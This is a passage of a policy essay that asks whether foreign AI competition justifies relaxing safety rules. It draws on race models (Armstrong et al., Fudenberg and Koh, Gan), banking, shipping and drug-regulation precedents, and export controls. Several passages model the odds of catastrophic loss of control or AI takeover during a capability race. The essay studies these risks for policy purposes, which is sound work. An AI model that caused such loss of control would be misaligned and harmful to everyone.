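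The same fear can also make any American lead seem too small. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to regulating the speed of AI development. Anyone who uses premise 3 to delay a rule should therefore say how many months of lead would be enough for them to accept the rule.

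### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

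Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments didn't put this in a written statement. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but his administration tightened chip restrictions the same week.

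Neither China nor the United States has agreed to slow AI development. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes their responses to Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too.

That reaction is the best direct evidence that China would refuse, but it came in response to an unusual offer. Amodei has no power to bind the United States, and his own president had rejected the idea. As Qian quotes it, his plan also called for keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible. Beijing had good reason to see this as a way to keep China behind permanently. Nobody has tested how China would respond if the American government offered equal limits on both sides.

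China's public statements don't settle the matter either. In the same month, its foreign ministry urged countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Officials may believe both statements. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. A government that confident in its control could take the danger seriously and still see no need to slow down in advance.

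### What would count as evidence

China's intentions are hard to infer because the same behavior often fits opposite aims. A country short of chips trains smaller models whether it is cautious or desperate to catch up. Leaders may also disagree with one another or change their minds, and secret projects don't appear in published plans. Actions that would be costly for a government that was bluffing are therefore more informative than speeches:

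- **Pooling compute.** If Beijing took chips from several companies and gave them to one training project, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI.
- **Buying chips.** A government that put speed above everything else would want every good chip it could get. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best it can legally buy, because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This suggests that China puts self-reliance ahead of speed, though Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad.
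- **Regulating internal models.** China would show restraint if its planned legislation required developers to test models for loss of control before using them in their own research.
- **Stopping a model for safety reasons.** The 2023 delays show that Beijing will hold up products for the sake of political control. Delaying a leading model because it could attack infrastructure would show that it will also give up some speed for safety.
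- **Reporting its own accidents.** Using the new channel to admit a serious failure in a Chinese model would cost Beijing some prestige and give its rival useful information.

The United States could improve such evidence by adopting a modest, temporary limit and offering to extend it if China did the same. China's response would be more informative than years of speeches. The risk would be small if the limit delayed American developers by only a few weeks and ended before AI began to speed up its own development.

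## Whether being first makes a country safer

Premise 4 is that a country gains more, in safety or some other benefit, from being ahead than from the rule it would give up to stay ahead. Economists and philosophers have built several models of AI races that bear on this. In most of them, a longer lead gives the leader room to be careful. But the leader often has little reason to be careful unless a rule requires it. Winning also brings much less safety if the loser's AI stays dangerous afterward.

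### The case for staying ahead

Suppose someone will build extremely powerful AI no matter what any one country does. If a careful country gets there first, it can set terms for everyone else, defend itself against people who misuse the technology, and use part of its lead for safety work before the most dangerous step. If it stops early, a less careful developer takes the lead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a case of this kind in a January 2026 essay. He wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He expected the critical period to come in the next several years, while China still can't make advanced chips in large numbers, and he wanted to "empower 'good' actors to keep 'bad' actors in check" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

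Military strategists have long reasoned similarly. Abiri traces the idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the strong side doesn't need to fight and the weak side would be foolish to. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the first country to lead would gain advantages that compound.

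Being first can help a country defend itself. A country with the first model able to find thousands of software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else has such a model, so a six-month lead gives it up to six months for repairs. But the repairs happen only if the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids get access before attackers do, which a rule on early testing or staged release would help ensure.

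The fear that a careless developer would take the lead is also reasonable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all. The article uses this risk to argue against racing, but the same risk might make a cautious country hesitate to stop alone.

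In the same essay, Amodei supported transparency rules and controls on chip exports, and he did not conclude that safety rules should be dropped. His argument supports deregulation only if one also assumes that the leader will be careful without rules.

### Why rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

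A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so the team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. It will do so unless it would rather lose to a safer rival, which means unless (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. The most safety the leader can afford without losing the race is therefore

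s = Δ / e

or full safety, if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, just as people who want to stay ahead would expect. Halving the enmity has exactly the same effect.

Under the same equations, if a law forces only the leader to be fully safe, the follower wins but needs to give up only 0.1 of safety. The chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to about 10 percent. Although the leader loses, its expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.45. With this lead, it would prefer to stay unregulated only if it thought a rival's victory was at least 87 percent as bad as a disaster, or if it hardly minded who won.

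That result depends on the model's assumption that the follower takes risks only because it is behind. People who worry about China usually mean that its developers or government would be careless in any case, and if they are right, binding the leader alone could be disastrous. There is a little evidence for the model's explanation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human volunteers to act less safely in a simplified race. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than governments do, but if the finding carries over, a larger American lead could make Chinese developers take more risks.

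The model's payoffs matter too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster hurts every team equally because each gets zero. Very high enmity can also outweigh any fear of disaster. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), actors who see coming second as an infinite loss will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The paper cites the 2024 resignations of OpenAI safety researchers, who said commercial schedules were taking precedence over safety, as a sign that companies already accept the shared risk to avoid coming second.

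### When rivals hold back

Teams in the Armstrong model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady pace, which raises the threshold of capability the world can handle. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays below that threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk that can grow the further it goes, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

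Whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with what they gain from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed. There are two cutoffs:

- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Either one would do better by racing.
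- If the danger is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
- If the danger is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by easing off for a while.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the danger between these, at 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by holding back until the rival catches up. That 1.5 percent gain is enough to keep both firms in a race that each would prefer to avoid.

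In the pacing outcome, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader is better off despite giving up its lead, so whoever stops first doesn't necessarily lose. But this works only when the danger is high enough and safety isn't too far behind. If safety is far behind, the leader in this model races forever.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing may therefore survive only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The conclusions differ because of timing.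 Teams that choose only once can use information about a close rival only to judge how much safety they must give up to win, while teams that can respond to each other can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, which discourages cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But governments may be harder to restrain than the firms in the model, which agree on how dangerous the technology is and cannot win the race permanently. If Washington thinks the danger is small, or if either side believes that winning would end the race permanently, the threat of a renewed race is a much weaker deterrent.

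### Competition inside the leading country

A country's lead makes AI safer only if its companies use the extra time to work on safety, but the leading American companies are also racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong the pressure from that rivalry would have to be to explain a full-speed race.

In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating engineering to outdoing human scientists in a full-speed "takeoff" that lasts 18 months. Companies' computing power doubles every six months, and each company uses 50 percent of it to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers.

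Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Some of the danger builds up each month a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Even so, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest.

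Three companies choose how much compute to devote to capability. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the gains of all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers *H* by at least

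Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival (0.075 per month) and π the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). For three companies, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5. If one rule set the same research share for all three, nobody could win the prize by speeding up, and a month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered *H* by just 0.25 percent.

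The race therefore takes 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while the best common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent. If one company voluntarily cut its capability research to almost nothing, the other two would slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

Gan assumed, rather than found, that companies would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose the strength of the prize so that they would race at that speed. The gain from delay also depends on safety research being productive. If it produced nothing, the companies would not slow down, either on their own or under a common rule.

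Still, the reasoning exposes a gap in the case for staying ahead. Without a common rule, each company in the leading country has a reason to keep going, but defenders of the case assume the country will act as one careful actor and slow down when the time comes. Repealing rules to lengthen the lead removes one way to make companies use that lead to slow down. President Trump's reply to Amodei in September suggests that the government might not restrain them either.

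However, a foreign rival limits what a common rule can do. In Gan's two-country version of the model, an American industry that followed the 69-month plan alone would lose its lead after about 14 months. If a rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best such rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent, not counting any danger from the rival's AI.

### What happens when only the leader slows down

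Gan adds a follower that starts six months behind, races throughout and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere under different American policies. The first two columns of figures apply if the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes the takeoff. The last column applies if the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too.

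| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | Part that starts with the follower's AI | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
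| Follows compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Raises safety research to 25% without slowing research | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

These results support arguments on both sides. If finishing first ends the danger, some unilateral rules greatly reduce the risk for everyone. The early pause reduces it by 51 percentage points, mostly because the leader uses the time for safety research. If the leader gives all its compute to customers instead, the same pause reduces it by only 9 points. A leader can also reduce the risk from 80 to 57 percent without slowing its capability research, by moving compute from customers to safety. American companies that did this would lose revenue but keep their lead.

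But when a follower is racing, two rules that sound cautious raise the total chance of catastrophe above the 80 percent of an unrestrained race. If there were no follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance from 75 to 65 percent, and the restriction to older models would lower it to 68 percent.

These rules backfire because they slow the leader late. Under the ceiling, the leader runs at nearly full speed while its models are fairly weak and the monthly danger is below the limit, then slows sharply when its models become dangerous. The follower keeps copying from the leader and closes in, until it could catch up in only 1.5 months if the leader stopped. Two countries then have extremely powerful AI at the same time, for longer than in a race, and one of them has done much less safety research. The part of the risk that comes from the follower's AI rises from 13 points to 47. Restricting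 research to older models has a similar effect, because that rule also slows the leader most when models are improving quickly.

An early pause avoids this. The leader stops while its models are still weak, so waiting adds little danger, and everything it learns protects every later model. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets it pull ahead again when it restarts. But the 12-month pause uses up the entire lead, so if the follower caught up a month or two sooner than expected, the leader would fall behind.

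A ceiling on risk needn't force the leader to slow down late in development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan in which a company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the normal development path once it has learned enough to stay under the ceiling. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to stay under the ceiling with no more than a year's delay, one version of the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. However, the model includes the foreign rival only as a limit on delay, so that figure leaves out the danger from the rival's AI. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

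The last column of the table is the most troubling for people who want to win the race. If an American victory doesn't make Chinese AI safe, a full race ends in catastrophe 99 percent of the time, and an early pause lowers that only to 94 percent. To justify assuming that the danger ends once one country wins, Gan suggests that the winner might carry out a "defensive intervention" that protects everyone. The argument for staying ahead depends on something like this being possible, but its defenders seldom explain what it would be. It might mean extremely good cyberdefenses, or forcing the other country to shut down its AI, which could start a war.

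If winning doesn't end the danger, the follower's safety practices matter more than the leader's speed. If the follower learned about safety as quickly as the leader normally does, the chance of catastrophe with the early pause would be 62 percent instead of 94. If it kept learning at its own slower pace but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the chance would be 47 percent. By these estimates, sharing safety research with a rival is much safer than keeping it secret.

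Gan says that these percentages describe a scenario, so they are not estimates of what will happen. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe, like the scenario's timing, is a judgment from the AI Futures Project. Gan also mentions much lower judgments, from a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 and from surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. The inputs also affect which policy looks best. With a 36-month takeoff, the leader should wait about 15 months before it pauses, and the pause leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 percent.

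The explanation for why the rules backfire is that late models are the most dangerous and a follower catches up when the leader slows. This explanation is more useful than the figures because it relies on fewer assumptions. It is a good reason to oppose a strict risk ceiling that binds only one country, but it has little bearing on laws such as SB 53, which hardly slow anyone at any stage.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

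A rule can also backfire without a foreign rival if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer decides how much safety to build in, the specialist can add more, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either or both.

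A minimum safety requirement can make a product less safe. Suppose a developer and a specialist both add safety to a product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. If the regulator requires the specialist to add at least 0.8, the developer can add nothing. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

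Many opponents of frontier rules propose regulating uses of AI rather than the models. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule on uses alone could leave the public less safe than no rule at all. Suitable standards on both the company that develops a model and the company that adapts it raised safety. In some cases both companies also earned more, because each could rely on the other to meet its standard.

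A weak rule can displace developers' voluntary safety work, but this depends on customers paying for safety, which gives developers a reason to provide it before any rule exists. Customers may well pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes. They have less reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on strangers, so developers may be doing little voluntary work on catastrophic risks that a weak rule could displace.

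### Whether unregulated speed creates its own dangers

The models count against premise 4, but Abiri goes further and argues that deregulation makes a country less secure at every stage. In the near term, he writes, cheap AI tools give criminals and propagandists abilities that once belonged to intelligence services, and deregulation removes the rules that would contain them: labels showing where a video came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to promote, and liability for foreseeable harm.

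One objection to Abiri's argument is that American rules don't apply to foreign models, so a propagandist can download a Chinese model and make unlabeled videos with it. Most of the rules Abiri discusses also apply to social media platforms rather than frontier developers, so they don't slow those developers down. A legislator could accept everything he says about disinformation and still doubt that a testing rule for new models would help.

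His case is stronger for biological weapons, a threat he expects in one to three years. He expects frontier models to guide small, modestly funded groups through making a pathogen more deadly, obtaining its DNA and spreading it. Here too, a group that an American developer turns away might get help from a foreign model some months later, but the delay helps if governments use it to prepare. One of the safeguards Abiri wants to protect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, works no matter which country's model the buyer used and doesn't slow AI developers at all.

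Abiri argues that, in the long term, racing "guarantees" that countries will deploy AI they can't control. That is too strong, since even the full-speed race in Gan's pessimistic scenario has a 20 percent chance of ending well if the winner can end the danger. But the scenario supports Abiri's main point, because 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in that race come from the leader's own AI. A country that considers only what its rival might build overlooks this larger risk.

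Organski's argument for overwhelming strength applies to a world in which one side is already far ahead, but a country that expects to fall permanently behind may act while it still can. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals for the United States and China to deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centers. Abiri cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that a race to human-level AI would make nuclear war more likely. A country could therefore be least safe during the months when it is pulling ahead, even if it would be secure once it had won.

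Racing also tends to increase secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy makes it harder for rivals to hold back. Rules that require developers to disclose what their internal models can do may therefore be more useful when the race is close.

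## Ways to meet foreign competition while keeping the rules

Someone can accept the first four premises of the argument from foreign rivals and still support keeping the rule, if there is a way to stay ahead that sacrifices less than relaxing it (premise 5). Governments have faced this problem in banking, shipping and medicine, and they often found ways to respond to foreign competitors without dropping the safeguard. The results were mixed, and some of the methods suit AI much better than others.

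### Raising the rival's standard

In January 1986 American regulators proposed that banks hold more capital against risky business. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. American banks badly needed more of it. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then couldn't repay. But the banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would undercut them if only American banks had to comply.

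Congress wanted stricter rules in return for an $8.4 billion contribution to the International Monetary Fund, but made those rules depend on an international agreement. The regulators set aside their own proposal and announced a joint one with the Bank of England in January 1987. Large foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so their governments could hardly ignore the proposal. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) concludes that the other governments agreed only after the United States used its financial power to make the old arrangement unavailable.

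Under the resulting Basel Accord of July 1988, banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted at half its value and required $4, and a loan to a rich country's government required no capital. Virtually every country with active international banks eventually adopted the accord, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*.

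Banks became better protected at first. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reports that the average capital ratio of major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, though investors were also demanding more capital by then.

The accord did less to even out competition. *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) found that it hadn't made competition between American and Japanese banks significantly more equal, because the two countries still differed in accounting, taxes and government support for banks. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32 percent from the accord, so investors evidently didn't expect it to take away those banks' advantage.

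One reason may be that Japan obtained a concession letting its banks count 45 percent of their unrealized gains on shares as capital, which made the rule easy to meet while the Tokyo stock market was booming. When share prices fell, that capital shrank. *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* (Ito and Sasaki, 2002) found that weaker banks tended to cut lending.

The accord's categories were also crude. A loan to a very safe company required the same $8 of capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so banks had a reason to choose it. They also learned to package good loans into securities and sell them, which reduced the capital they needed by more than it reduced their risk. Regulators proposed a replacement in 1999 but didn't finish it until 2004. Oatley blames governments that were protecting their own banks, and suggests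 that countries agree on broad principles, write the details at home and review one another's rules.

In American Banker's *It's Time for the US to Withdraw from the Basel Capital Accords*, a former official of the agency that insures American deposits argues that the United States should have acted alone. He says the country with the strongest banks wins in the end, and points out that Japan's weakly capitalized banks soon suffered huge losses. If he is right, American banks had less to fear from a unilateral rule than they claimed.

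The United States might start an AI version of the Basel bank capital rules by agreeing on a minimum testing standard with Britain or the EU, then pressing China to adopt it. But other countries copied the Basel rules partly because a bank that fell short looked unsafe to its lenders. Rules against money laundering spread much more slowly, because countries that offered bank secrecy made money from it. A 1988 American law that threatened to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the dollar payment system had little effect, and governments then had to set up an international body to embarrass the holdouts.

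AI testing has something in common with both. A hospital or bank would probably prefer a model that has passed a respected test, but some customers will prefer one that refuses fewer requests. China also depends less on selling AI models to Americans than Japanese banks depended on access to New York. Basel took nearly seven years from the first American proposal to the deadline for compliance. A similar schedule for AI would run to 2033, several years after many forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research.

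### Binding everyone who sells in the market

A government can also apply its rule to foreign companies that want to do business in its territory, without waiting for their own governments to agree. Shipping is the classic case. An owner can register a ship in a country with lax safety enforcement and undercut owners who register in stricter ones. Under a 1982 memorandum, the Paris MoU, European maritime authorities inspect foreign merchant ships in their ports "without discrimination as to flag". The signatories also wanted to avoid distorting competition between ports, since a port that inspected strictly on its own might lose traffic to its neighbors. *Port State Control*, by the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations shipping agency), describes such inspections as a "second line of defence" behind the country of registration.

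Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans. From 2023 to 2025, 44 of 138 inspections of ships flying Cameroon's flag ended in detention, compared with 23 of 1,742 for Norway's. A ship earns nothing while it is detained, so the inspections reduce the advantage of registering in a country with lax oversight.

The political scientist David Vogel described a stronger version of this effect, which he called the "California effect", in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers learned to build cleaner cars because they wanted to sell there. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level. German carmakers, which already had to meet American limits on the cars they exported, supported strict European limits too, while their French and Italian competitors resisted.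 Companies that already comply with a strict rule have a reason to want it imposed on their competitors.

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. California's SB 53 could also bind Chinese developers, but only if lawmakers changed the compute threshold that now excludes their models.

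A rule like this affects only models sold or offered in the market. A model that a Chinese developer uses only for its own research, or that the Chinese army runs on its own computers, never comes before a European regulator. The rule therefore does little to address fears of a military defeat or a race to self-improving AI. It also does little about open weights that have already been published, because a criminal in Paris can download a copy from a server in another country, and a fine doesn't remove that copy. Shipping has the same weakness. The Paris MoU's leaders admit, in Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*, that port inspection can't deal with "shadow fleets" that never call at ports in their region.

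Powerful countries may also retaliate. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress passed a law that let the transportation secretary bar American airlines from complying. The EU soon exempted flights to and from other continents. Ship inspection has met less resistance, in part because it enforces standards that most countries had already accepted by treaty.

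### Making the regulator faster

If a rule causes delay because the regulator is short of staff, the government can hire more people and leave the rule alone. The best-known example is the American drug approval system. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Approvals slowed. In 1973, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many more new drugs were available only in Britain than only in the United States. Critics blamed regulation for this "drug lag", much as critics of AI rules now warn about China.

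Congress eventually took a different approach with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charged drug companies fees that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to spend on faster reviews. In return, the agency aimed to decide 90 percent of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. The agency could still reject applications, and companies still had to prove that a drug was safe and effective.

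According to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, the FDA increased its reviewing staff by 77 percent in eight years. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA had lagged behind Europe, but it became faster. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of approvals from 2001 to 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, against 366 at its European counterpart. Of the drugs that both approved, 64 percent reached the American market first.

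Researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office found that about 3.5 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years after the law later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.1 percent for the eight years before, a difference too small to prove much. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and said they couldn't reproduce the result. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study in 2012.

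Even if Carpenter is right, the law may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years at most.

No American AI rule requires approval before release, but the voluntary government reviews under the June 2026 order could cause similar queues. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, has the most relevant staff, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends giving it at least $84 million a year. Raising that $84 million through fees would add little to developers' costs, since it is at most about 0.3 percent of what Scott Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost to train.

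More staff can't shorten tests such as observing a model's behavior over weeks of use. Qualified AI testers are scarce, and developers can outbid the government for them. An agency that depends on fees from a few companies may also become reluctant to displease them. Carpenter's findings suggest letting the regulator extend a deadline when it has found a specific problem, so that it doesn't approve a doubtful model just because time is up.

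### Widening the lead by other means

If the goal is to preserve the American lead, the government can restrict what China gets. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer or fall of 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add about 10 times as much. If the government allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2.

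By the rule of thumb used earlier to estimate the delay from safety rules, a drop from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would mean losing about 8 to 17 months, compared with less than a week for the safety rules. This comparison exaggerates the immediate effect because the projections cover only the chips added in one year, not the total each country owns. Even so, a politician who opposes SB 53 because of China but supports selling China the chips is accepting a far larger loss than the one they want to prevent.

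The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had only about $50 million a year for work on chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Chinese developers could also avoid the controls by renting American chips in foreign data centers. To limit this, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented American chips abroad.

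Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and use its existing ones more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten replies that China would try to make its own chips anyway, and that its researchers were already working as hard as they could on efficiency. The first reply is convincing because Beijing has long subsidized the industry, but the second is harder to check. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales, and China has retaliated by restricting mineral exports. They are easier to justify on military grounds than on commercial ones.

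The other way to protect a lead is to stop the rival from copying. Gan compares the two approaches in the model described earlier, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.
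- Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months.

In the model, security helps most because the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader, so its own chips matter less. If Chinese developers do most of their own research, chip controls would help more and security less. The model also leaves out a connection between the two measures, since distillation takes computing power too. Nobody knows the true share of progress that comes from the leader, which is a good reason to use both.

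To protect a lead from copying, the Institute for Progress recommends that government agencies write common guidelines for securing model weights, test them in a government facility, and help companies detect distillation. These measures would support safety rules, since weights that spies can't steal are also harder for terrorists to get. But halving diffusion would be difficult, because security does little to stop ideas from spreading through published research or people who change jobs. Very strict security would also slow the developers' own staff, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

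### Rules that depend on the rival's conduct

A legislature that worries about premise 3 can make its rules depend on what the rival does. Suppose Congress required 60 days of testing before the release of the most dangerous models. The law could cut this to 20 days if China had no similar requirement after two years, or extend a limit on research compute only if China adopted a similar limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to speed up again keeps companies from racing, and a clause like this makes the threat public in advance.

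The EU tried something similar with climate policy. In 2007 it promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU never raised the target to 30 percent, so the offer seems to have had little influence on the others, but it did let the EU begin without waiting for them.

In the Basel case, Congress delayed the stricter rule until there was a deal, so the rule's opponents had a reason to hope the talks would fail. A rule that starts now and loosens if the rival refuses to match it protects people in the meantime. It also gives the rival a reason to match it, because refusing would loosen the limits on the rival's competitors.

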